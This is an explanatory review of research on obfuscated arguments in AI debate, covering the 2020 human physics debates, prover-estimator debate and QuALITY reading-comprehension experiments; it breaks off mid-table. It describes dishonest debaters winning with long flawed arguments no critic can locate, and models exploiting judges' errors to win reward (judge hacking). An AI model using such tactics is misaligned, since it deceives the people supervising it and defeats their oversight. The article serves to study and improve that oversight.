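# Do language models already produce flawed arguments that no one can refute? The evidence from debate and proof checking

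## What an obfuscated argument is, and how it differs from a judge's mistake

An obfuscated argument argues for a false conclusion through many plausible steps, and nobody can find its flaw without much more effort than it took to write. Even an opponent who knows the conclusion is false cannot say which step is wrong. The idea comes from research on AI debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

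Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game in which two copies of a model receive a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only a small point about passports and can ignore everything else about Alaska and Bali. In some versions, only one debater defends an answer, and the other, the critic, only points out what is wrong with it.

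### Why a weak judge would supervise a strong model

Developers train models by rewarding good outputs, so someone or something must tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can do this when the output is a number or code with tests, but not for most open-ended work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project contains dozens of defensible choices and some indefensible ones, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to check the result.

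Rewarding a model for answers that look right is a poor substitute for rewarding correct ones. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. A model in training can also learn the judge's systematic errors and exploit them to win approval without answering correctly, which is called judge hacking.

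Debate is meant to reduce how much a judge has to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a software project. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the model that wrote the code traces the function through that input. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently in the version the company runs. A judge can look up the version number in a minute, without having read the code. This approach relies on a claim central to Irving and his co-authors' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they described as an empirical matter.

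To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) use a comparison they call consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. The assigned answer is right half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval. In their experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. This information asymmetry let people of similar ability play expert and non-expert.

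Research on mathematical proofs instead uses a prover, which writes a solution, and a verifier (a model, a person or a program), which accepts or rejects it. The verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of flawed solutions it accepts. There is usually no critic, so the verifier has to find the flaw as well as rule on it.

### The 2020 finding

In 2019 a team at OpenAI began to test debate with people in place of models. The debaters understood physics well and the judges did not. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thinking about concepts but little calculation. One puzzle was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than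 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

At first the debates fell well short of that, for reasons that had little to do with hard-to-find flaws. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. They also exploited loose wording. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside, Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. An honest opponent could see the trick perfectly well, but explaining it to a judge in 250 characters was another matter. The team answered with new rules. Each round now narrowed the dispute to one contested claim, and a debater could put clarifying questions to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which would not know which reading was about to become convenient. (People cannot be copied, so the human games needed a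 stand-in, such as a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.)

One problem survived the new rules. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They set out the conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
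- The argument is so long that no simple search is likely to hit a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

An argument is obfuscated only if the honest debater is also unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found by now.

The word "neither" in the last condition includes the dishonest debater, who doesn't know where the error is either. Cross-examination therefore can't make them reveal its location.

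The formal-logic version that Barnes and Christiano add shows most clearly how someone can build an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks another proposition A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts that A holds and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is the implication, because a true proposition cannot imply a false one; otherwise it is A itself. With suitably chosen further propositions, the debater can split each assertion in two again, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. Ten rounds of splitting leave 1,024 assertions, one of them false. A critic who doesn't know whether the added propositions are true cannot tell which assertion that is.

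Under the rules of the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could show no flaw in it, so a debater could win this way. Reversing the rule so that long, unrefuted arguments lose would also penalize honest arguments, which can be long and depend just as heavily on every step. For one puzzle, an honest argument had reached about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The two sides barely differed on single claims (the widest gap was roughly 100% against 96%), and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to side with honesty, which is probably too much to ask, according to the post.

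Suppose one debater defends a complicated argument, and the other says it must contain a mistake but cannot point to it. Every step the judge checks turns out fine. The judge would see the same thing whether a dishonest critic was attacking a sound argument or an honest critic was attacking an obfuscated one. An honest expert may have excellent grounds for suspicion, such as a feel, acquired over hundreds of problems, for which approaches to a mechanics problem turn messy. But that feel does not break down into steps that a layperson can check.

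The evidence for the finding is more limited than its influence suggests. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they published argument trees for three of them. They gave no success rate. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically", and Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. Their post gives a precise definition and some worked examples from a single domain, all judged by the people who made them.

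### The RSA-2048 example

The paper's simplest illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater argues that RSA-2048 is composite because a standard test shows that it is. A two-part proof shows that the test is reliable. The first part says that a certain lemma is true, and the second says that the lemma implies the test is never wrong when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is not composite by picking a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor smaller than X and no prime factor larger than X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But X is chosen so that a factor is about as likely to be smaller than X as larger, so the honest debater can't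 tell which claim to attack. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor RSA-2048 by repeating the question with different values of X until they had narrowed the range to a prime factor. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its two parts is wrong without being able to say which.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues imagined a debater who lies about how many primes there are below some huge number. The liar must also state the count for the lower half of the range. The critic says which half contains the lie, the liar splits that half, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can check. This is the same halving game, but here the critic always wins, because the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and the critic can simply count the primes. Without that power,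 the critic can only guess at random which half contains the lie. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the same point about obfuscated arguments in general, that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because the two arguments look too different. An honest debater could plausibly persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be far easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Failing to find a mistake would then be some evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find a factor would be almost no evidence that none exists. The proof is also short enough to read in full. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, and pointed to incorrect mathematical proofs that people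 believed for years.

A later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), extends the example to many steps. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into a very large number of intervals and claims that each one contains no factors. At most two of these claims are false, and the critic has no better method than checking every interval.

### What spot checks can and cannot do

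If nobody can tell where the flaw is, the judge might check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. Checking 20 of them at random finds the flaw 2% of the time, and the judge would have to check 500 to have an even chance of finding it. Finding no flaw in 20 steps is also only weak evidence that the argument is flawless. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawless or to have one flaw, the probability that it is flawless should rise only to about 50.5%.

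The difficulty of checking an argument depends on how few steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, as well as on how many steps there are. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong, the same 20 checks would catch at least one about 88% of the time. Li and colleagues give an example in which a debater claims that most published papers in a field support an assumption, because two thirds of them do. If the majority claim is false, no more than half do, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. A critic who picks one paper at random from the supposed two thirds therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false report, and ten independent picks raise that to about 94%. If the debater instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority, and the critic may have to check all 50.

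So an obfuscated argument has to be fragile as well as long. This matters for experiments with language models, because if a long, tangled answer contains a dozen independent errors, a critic can easily find one by checking a sample of the steps.

### Three explanations for a wrong answer that wins

Obfuscation is one of several possible explanations when a judge accepts a wrong answer. This report sorts the evidence into three categories, a division that is not standard in the literature.

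In a judge failure, the judge accepts the wrong answer even though the critic stated the flaw or the judge could have seen it unaided. In a critic failure, the critic could have found the flaw with about as much effort as it took to produce the argument, but either missed it or did not state it clearly. An argument is obfuscated when that much effort would not have been enough to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a gap in computation, where the dishonest side uses an efficient strategy and the honest side must solve an intractable problem to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the flaw be intractable for both debaters to find. Because the definition depends on relative effort, a critic with vastly more computing time may easily find a flaw that is obfuscated between equals.

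A hypothetical debate shows the difference. A town wants to know whether its reservoir will last through 120 days without rain. Both debaters were trained on the records of hundreds of reservoirs and can tell that it won't, but one of them is assigned to argue that it will.

Suppose the defender multiplies the town's daily water use in January by 120 days. The critic says that the drought will come in July and shows the judge the utility's table, where the July figure is far higher. It is a judge failure if the judge still rules that the water will last because the defender sounds more confident.

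Or suppose the defender uses the same January figure, and the critic has the same table but spends the whole debate on evaporation, so the judge never hears about July. This is critic failure, and even a perfectly careful judge might have made the same ruling.

Now suppose that the town has no summer records. The defender adds up 1,000 small estimates of demand, leakage and seepage, street by street. All of them look reasonable, but one is badly wrong, and the reservoir lasts only if that one is right. The defender doesn't know which one it is. The critic says that the total cannot be correct, but it checks 20 estimates and finds no errors. The only reason it can give for its doubts is that reservoirs like this one tend to run dry. The judge rules for the defender, and this time the argument is obfuscated.

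The three transcripts end in the same verdict, so a judge's error rate is not enough to identify obfuscation. Someone has to show that a capable critic, told that the conclusion was false, looked for the flaw and could not find it.

Researchers use "obfuscation" loosely, which makes cases harder to sort. Michael and colleagues write of debaters "obfuscating" evidence when they keep it from the judge, although the debater knows exactly what is missing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) paraphrases the 2020 problem as one of long, complicated arguments to which the correct debater has no simple and concise rebuttal. That would include cases in which the critic has found the flaw but needs a page to explain it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes such a case, a misleading argument that takes so long to refute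 that the judge "runs out of patience". The iceberg trick belongs with these cases, because the honest debater knew where the flaw was. The failure was the critic's or the judge's, depending on how clearly the critic put the point.

Two other cases are common in work on proofs, and neither fully meets the 2020 definition. In the first, the prover does not know that its proof is wrong. For example, a model attempts a theorem, leaves a gap, and presents the proof as complete. Many of the historical proofs that mathematicians wrongly accepted were presumably like this. The flaw may be extremely well hidden, but the definition requires both sides to know that the conclusion is false. That condition is not met here, and often there is no second side. In the second case, the theorem is true but the proof is flawed. A checker has no counterexample to show that the proof must be wrong, and accepting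 the proof does not lead to a false belief about the theorem. Experiments on either case can measure how hard it is to find a flaw in a long piece of reasoning, but they don't show whether an opponent who knew from the start that the conclusion was false would also have failed to find it.

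## How researchers read the evidence

Researchers who work on debate generally accept that obfuscated arguments can exist, because factoring supplies an example. They disagree about how often such arguments would occur in practice and whether any experiment since 2020 could have detected one. There are four main readings of the evidence, and Barnes and Irving each hold parts of more than one.

### A dishonest strategy that works on most questions

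Irving and others had pointed out years before 2020 that debate could fail wherever playing well takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano said they were adding only the observation that, in debates held in ordinary language, a dishonest debater could often create such a situation on purpose, and that the result looked much like honest play. They took this as a sign that there might be "fairly general dishonest strategies" and that the problem was not confined to a few topics. Their construction does not depend on physics, since most subjects have plenty of claims that sound relevant and could easily be either true or false.

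Some researchers think that trained models, like human experts, may be right for reasons that a layperson cannot check. A model's concepts may let it answer the original question quickly but give it no help with an argument that someone has built from quite different claims.

The team had also tried to find better judges. The people they first hired through Positly, an online recruitment service, often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly, so the team added a screening test. To pass, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out people who were careless or knew physics. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem even after this screening.

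Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. Irving and his co-authors had used it to prove that a judge with modest computing time could supervise answers to any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. By adding cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano extended this to a still larger class, NEXP. Both proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited too, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can essentially trust only answers in a smaller class, MA, where someone can write out the whole proof and a checker can read it. Debate then adds little, since both sides could write out their proofs and have a model look for errors. Barnes and Christiano also believe that many important decisions rest on arguments too long and too fragile to check this way.

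They were writing before the experiments with language models, but their account implies that finding no obfuscation in small experiments is little reassurance. They noted that the benefit of obfuscation to a liar is less obvious in free-form debates, where the liar can also dodge questions and twist words. The problem became clear once the rules had made those tactics harder to use. A commenter on their post added that models might be able to obfuscate even if people aren't naturally good at it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the human games. Because obfuscation emerged there without anyone planning it, they think debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards it.

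### Mistakes that better judges and critics would avoid

People who run debates between language models mostly report simpler failures than obfuscated arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and maths if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was good enough to benefit when it judged debates between copies of Opus 4.6. Some of the judges that did not benefit were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. Others summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check, so a flawed argument could get past them without being obfuscated.

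Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe judge hacking in similar terms in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. They write that the judge gets fooled into giving high rewards for bad answers, and that adding an opponent makes this less common. Their team at Google DeepMind also tested a deliberately weakened judge, which the critic could easily sway. Giving the model that gave the answer an extra turn to reply to the critic made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without that turn.

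That last result is good evidence that the judge was at fault. If another turn from the same model can repair much of the damage, the model already had a useful argument available. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has no useful arguments left and could use another turn only to repeat that there must be a mistake somewhere. The evidence isn't perfectly clean, because the first model also used its extra turn for bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent. Even so, the weakened judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details than before.

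None of these experimenters claims to have ruled out obfuscation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes its experimental protocol from theoretical ones designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. It also says that a safety case based on debate would need further assumptions, including ones about obfuscation, whether training converges, and whether models explore enough strategies.

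The choice of questions also limits what this work can show. Experimenters need known answers to score a judge, and questions with known answers tend to have solutions that a critic can check in reasonable time. The 2020 team encountered obfuscation only after dealing with evasion and wordplay, so early experiments should turn up many ordinary mistakes whether or not obfuscation would appear later.

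### Arguments that do not hinge on every step

Obfuscation would matter much less if the honest side could usually give an argument that is reasonably short and survives a few mistakes. The judge could then rely on that argument, and a debater with only a long, fragile one would be at a disadvantage. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes rules intended to produce this outcome.

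In earlier versions of debate, the critic chose which step to attack, and an obfuscated argument won because the critic had no way to choose well. The new rules move that burden to the side that makes the argument. The prover, Alice, breaks the question into parts, and the estimator, Bob, only says how likely each part is to be true. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

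1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice gains points if these probabilities conflict with Bob's earlier number in the direction she named. She loses points if they conflict in the other direction. Bob's score is always the reverse of hers.
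5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new question, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the end, a human judge rules on a claim small enough to check directly. Alice gains if Bob's probability for it was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his view that the overall claim is false, and he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice now has to pick a subclaim and bet against his 90%. If she says it is too low and the judge checks the subclaim, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

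A dishonest Bob can give the same reply to a sound argument with ten parts, flatly denying a true claim while making only a small error on each subclaim. An honest Alice knows all ten subclaims are true and can bet safely, but she wins only 0.1 because each of Bob's numbers is only ten points off. The rules compensate by raising the stakes in each round, so that an honest Alice wins back more than she has lost once Bob starts telling the truth or the judge steps in. How fast the stakes have to rise depends on how stable her argument is.

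Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. When ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, because ten risks of 1% can add up to 10%. For a majority claim that two thirds of the papers support, as in Li and colleagues' example, ρ is only 4, however many papers there are. To deny that majority outright, Bob has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some paper, which gives Alice a much larger error to point to.

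They prove two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover, Alice, can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points if she has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, however powerful Bob is. Here d is the depth of the debate. Soundness protects the judge from a dishonest prover. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who needs only somewhat more computation than she does to hold her expected score close to zero if she always answers wrongly, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can evaluate its subclaims. Telling the truth therefore scores higher than lying, on average across many questions.

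The size of the advantage affects how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. At a depth of three, an honest Alice can count on 1/256 of a point if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the depth, which gives about 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. When every subclaim has to hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims per round, and the signal is about as weak as when a critic attacks steps at random.

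The soundness guarantee also has weaknesses. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, or about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice divides each question into very few parts. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, makes the same point about debate in general, arguing that a game in which honesty is the best strategy is useless if practical training never finds that strategy.

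The main theorem in the earlier preprint contained an error because of how the preprint defined stability. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found it and fixed it by changing the definition to the one given here.

How much this helps depends on how often there is a stable argument for the truth. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that such an argument is always possible with enough independent pieces of evidence. They left open how often people can find such evidence or tell that it is independent. The 2026 paper discusses the hope that questions fall into two groups. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Prover-estimator debate could handle empirical claims, which usually rest on many uncertain observations.

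In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, then at the UK AI Security Institute, asked her to explain. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the ability to accept true claims. He thought most people who knew about the problem would learn something important from a proof that a protocol can still reject false claims.

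Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, and that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. A judge can avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest ones, such as the long physics arguments from 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject an honest prover's argument if the prover has no sturdier one to offer. They say it has to, because it cannot tell true and false arguments of this type apart.

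Barnes would instead like a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, they would know where to look in the proof about the primality test, because they understand the mathematics well enough to judge each lemma quickly, but they would not know where to look among the claims about factors. She and Irving agree that stability is not enough and that the argument also has to be compact. Barnes pointed to a case from Christiano in which there may be no such argument. A model that learns to translate a language without seeing a translation might be right about what a sentence means but have no compact way to show it.

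When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, a condition that matters for experiments. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to hide things from Bob. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Irving agreed that this could break the method, because the human rulings that the debate rests on have to be sound. So even the most developed answer to obfuscation depends on a capable critic and a reasonably reliable judge.

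### Experiments that could not have found it

In the same discussion, Irving offered a reason why so little evidence has appeared since 2020. He wrote that later experiments on supervising strong models, with or without debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". An underpowered experiment is too small or too insensitive to reveal a real effect. He thought that, as a result, researchers had done too little detailed empirical work on the problem.

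Irving did not say which ways he meant, but Barnes's answer suggests one. She agreed with him and criticised studies that test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Such studies need many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow. She preferred to test whether the judge reaches the correct answer with very high reliability, the standard used in the 2020 experiments. The difference matters for obfuscation because debate can comfortably beat consultancy even when one wrong answer in ten still wins, and because a short question leaves a liar little room for a long argument.

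Barnes was also less sure of her finding than its reputation suggests. She called it "definitely plausible" that her general method for constructing obfuscated arguments does not work, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought that the honest debaters in 2020 might have used the wrong tactics, and that more independent lines of evidence might have made their arguments less dependent on every step. If so, a better honest debater could have won some of the original cases.

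Irving has since become more definite. In an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, recorded on June 29, 2026, he said there is still no good solution to the problem, a year after he and Brown-Cohen announced prover-estimator debate. He expects the problem to affect any method in which models help to supervise stronger models, including methods without a debate. He was not certain, but thought there was a good chance this would happen once models are too capable for people to supervise reliably.

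He also explained why we can learn little about this from experiments with current models. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points, he said, but models lose accuracy after a couple of turns and the debate breaks down, so some of the known obstacles don't show up "at the current scale". He cited no particular experiment for this limit, and it may not last, since models have been improving quickly at other kinds of long tasks. But if he is right, a typical model debate ends before an obfuscated argument could develop, and we can conclude almost nothing from finding none in the transcripts.

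If the experiments were too weak to detect obfuscation, they also cannot support Barnes and Christiano's suspicion that it is common. The 2020 work is enough reason to take the problem seriously, but it does not show how often a language model would win by obfuscation.

### Where the readings part

When a model wins a debate while defending a wrong answer, the most important question is whether a critic with similar resources could have found the flaw. Barnes and Christiano would expect that on some questions the critic could not, however well it was trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would also ask whether the honest debater had a stable argument available and failed to use it.

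If the critic did find the flaw, the transcript should show whether it said so. A critic that noticed an error but used its turn on something else needs different training from one that never noticed. If the critic stated the flaw plainly, researchers still need to check whether the judge understood it, since a judge that only summarises what it reads may not have. Researchers who blame judges and critics would expect most wins for wrong answers to come from failures like these, and to become rarer as models improve. If Barnes and Christiano are right, the decline should eventually stop, leaving some wrong answers that win even with better judges. On Brown-Cohen and colleagues' account, those answers should be concentrated in subjects such as mathematics, where one bad step can ruin the whole argument.

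Finally, researchers disagree about whether training makes a model's flaws harder to find than its ordinary mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation concentrates a model's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving gave the milder example of a Go program that trains against only one fixed opponent, learns tricks that beat it, and then loses badly to anyone stronger.

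An error that a reviewer tends to miss may still be easy to find, though. A model trained against a weak judge can be rewarded for mistakes that a competent critic would spot at once. Adding a critic to the debate reduces that reward, which fits what Brown-Cohen and Kenton report. If the critic is as capable as the model, the model has fewer such mistakes to exploit, and the ones that still win may increasingly be ones that neither can find.

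## Debates in which only the debaters can read the source text

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from reading comprehension tasks. Experimenters let the debaters read a short story, hide it from the judge, and ask a question about it. One debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. A wrong answer can win if the honest debater fails to refute it, or if the judge overlooks the refutation.

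### How the experiments work

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For the debates of 2023 and 2024, experimenters picked hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are invented, judges can rarely guess the answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges initially put the odds within five percentage points of 50% in 91% of debates.

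Debaters write in their own words and can quote the story. Software marks each quotation that matches the story word for word, so the judge knows that a marked passage is genuine.

One story Michael and colleagues used is *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to Cuban agents. The question was whether he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the second answer, which was wrong, quoted Pashkov as saying "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". After one round, the judge gave that answer a 70% chance. The honest debater had quoted a report that the Cubans accused a fat little Russian of framing them, and the judge asked how he had framed them. The honest debater then quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car.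 The judge ended up giving the right answer a 99% chance. When a consultant defended the wrong answer to the same question with no opponent, the judge didn't reach the right one.

Pashkov's remark appears in the story, so checking quotations could not have shown that the answer was wrong. The judge needed to see another passage, and only the opponent had a reason to supply it.

### Two studies that found no benefit

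The first attempts gave judges a brief look at the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short extracts as evidence. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. The workers did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments. On questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, they were right 68% of the time with only the story, 73% with the story and extracts, and 72% with the story, extracts and arguments. The wrong side therefore won about 28% of these one-round debates. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as too misleading.

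The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. The group added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time 16 judges, chosen for accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They picked the wrong answer 20.7% of the time after reading the arguments and rebuttals, compared with 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and extracts. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the payments gave judges more reason to abstain when unsure.

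The researchers rated a sample of the arguments against the best one available, and the average was above 7 out of 10 on both sides, so poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters. They also note that the writers never had to keep defending their claims until the judge's doubts were resolved.

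### People and GPT-4 as debaters

Michael and colleagues removed both limits in 2023. Their judges could not open the story, and each debate continued until the judge chose to stop. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Judges stated a probability for each answer after every round and lost a few points for each extra round they requested.

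Judges chose the wrong answer in 16% of 154 debates between people and 26% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Most of the difference came from dishonest consultants, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may have come from the questions, since the debaters considered about one in ten open to argument. The researchers estimated that perfect judging would score only about 92.5%.

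When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, adding an opponent made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. They chose the wrong answer in 22% of 87 debates and 20% of 76 consultancies. This reflects the limits of a 2023 model more than the limits of debate, because GPT-4 argued badly on both sides. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also saw through a dishonest GPT-4 consultant 87% of the time.

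The team then read the roughly two dozen human debates that the wrong side had won and recorded everything that contributed to each loss. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument but the judge missed it. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement, and in 17%, the judge misread the question.

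### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

The strongest results with this design came a year later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only language models as debaters and tried to make them better at winning. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

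When GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, without access to the story, it chose the wrong answer in 24% of debates. A judge who could read the story got 7.5% of the questions wrong. The 21 human judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions, and chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

The model judge was wrong 46% of the time in consultancy, which makes debate look especially good. Julian Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about these studies, said that this judge was far too easy for a consultant to exploit because it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would be wrong half the time, since half of the assigned answers are wrong. The gap between debate's 24% error rate and consultancy's 46% is therefore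 partly due to how readily this one judge accepted answers that nobody disputed.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Better debating helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants led judges to more wrong verdicts. If selecting for persuasiveness had been turning up wrong arguments that no opponent could refute, accuracy in debates should have fallen too.

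This is only modest evidence, because the dishonest debaters were handicapped by earlier training that favours honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The experimenters reduced this problem by choosing wrong answers that the story made tempting and adjusting the instructions. Choosing the best of 16 attempts also improves a debater much less than training it to win. In later work on trained debaters, Michael and others again found that judges became more accurate as debaters improved.

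Several human judges ruled on each question, and Khan and colleagues combined up to six of their verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones. This raised accuracy in debates from 88% to as much as 98%, which leaves about one question in 47 wrong. If many of the questions had allowed an argument that nobody could refute, several judges should have got the same questions wrong, and combining verdicts would have helped much less. Most of the individual judges' errors seem to have come from a lapse by one judge or a weak performance in one debate.

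### Why the wrong side won

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts of all the human-judged debates that the wrong side won, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Their categories largely match those of Michael and colleagues. A wrong verdict can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What contributed to the loss | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues, model debaters |
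|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
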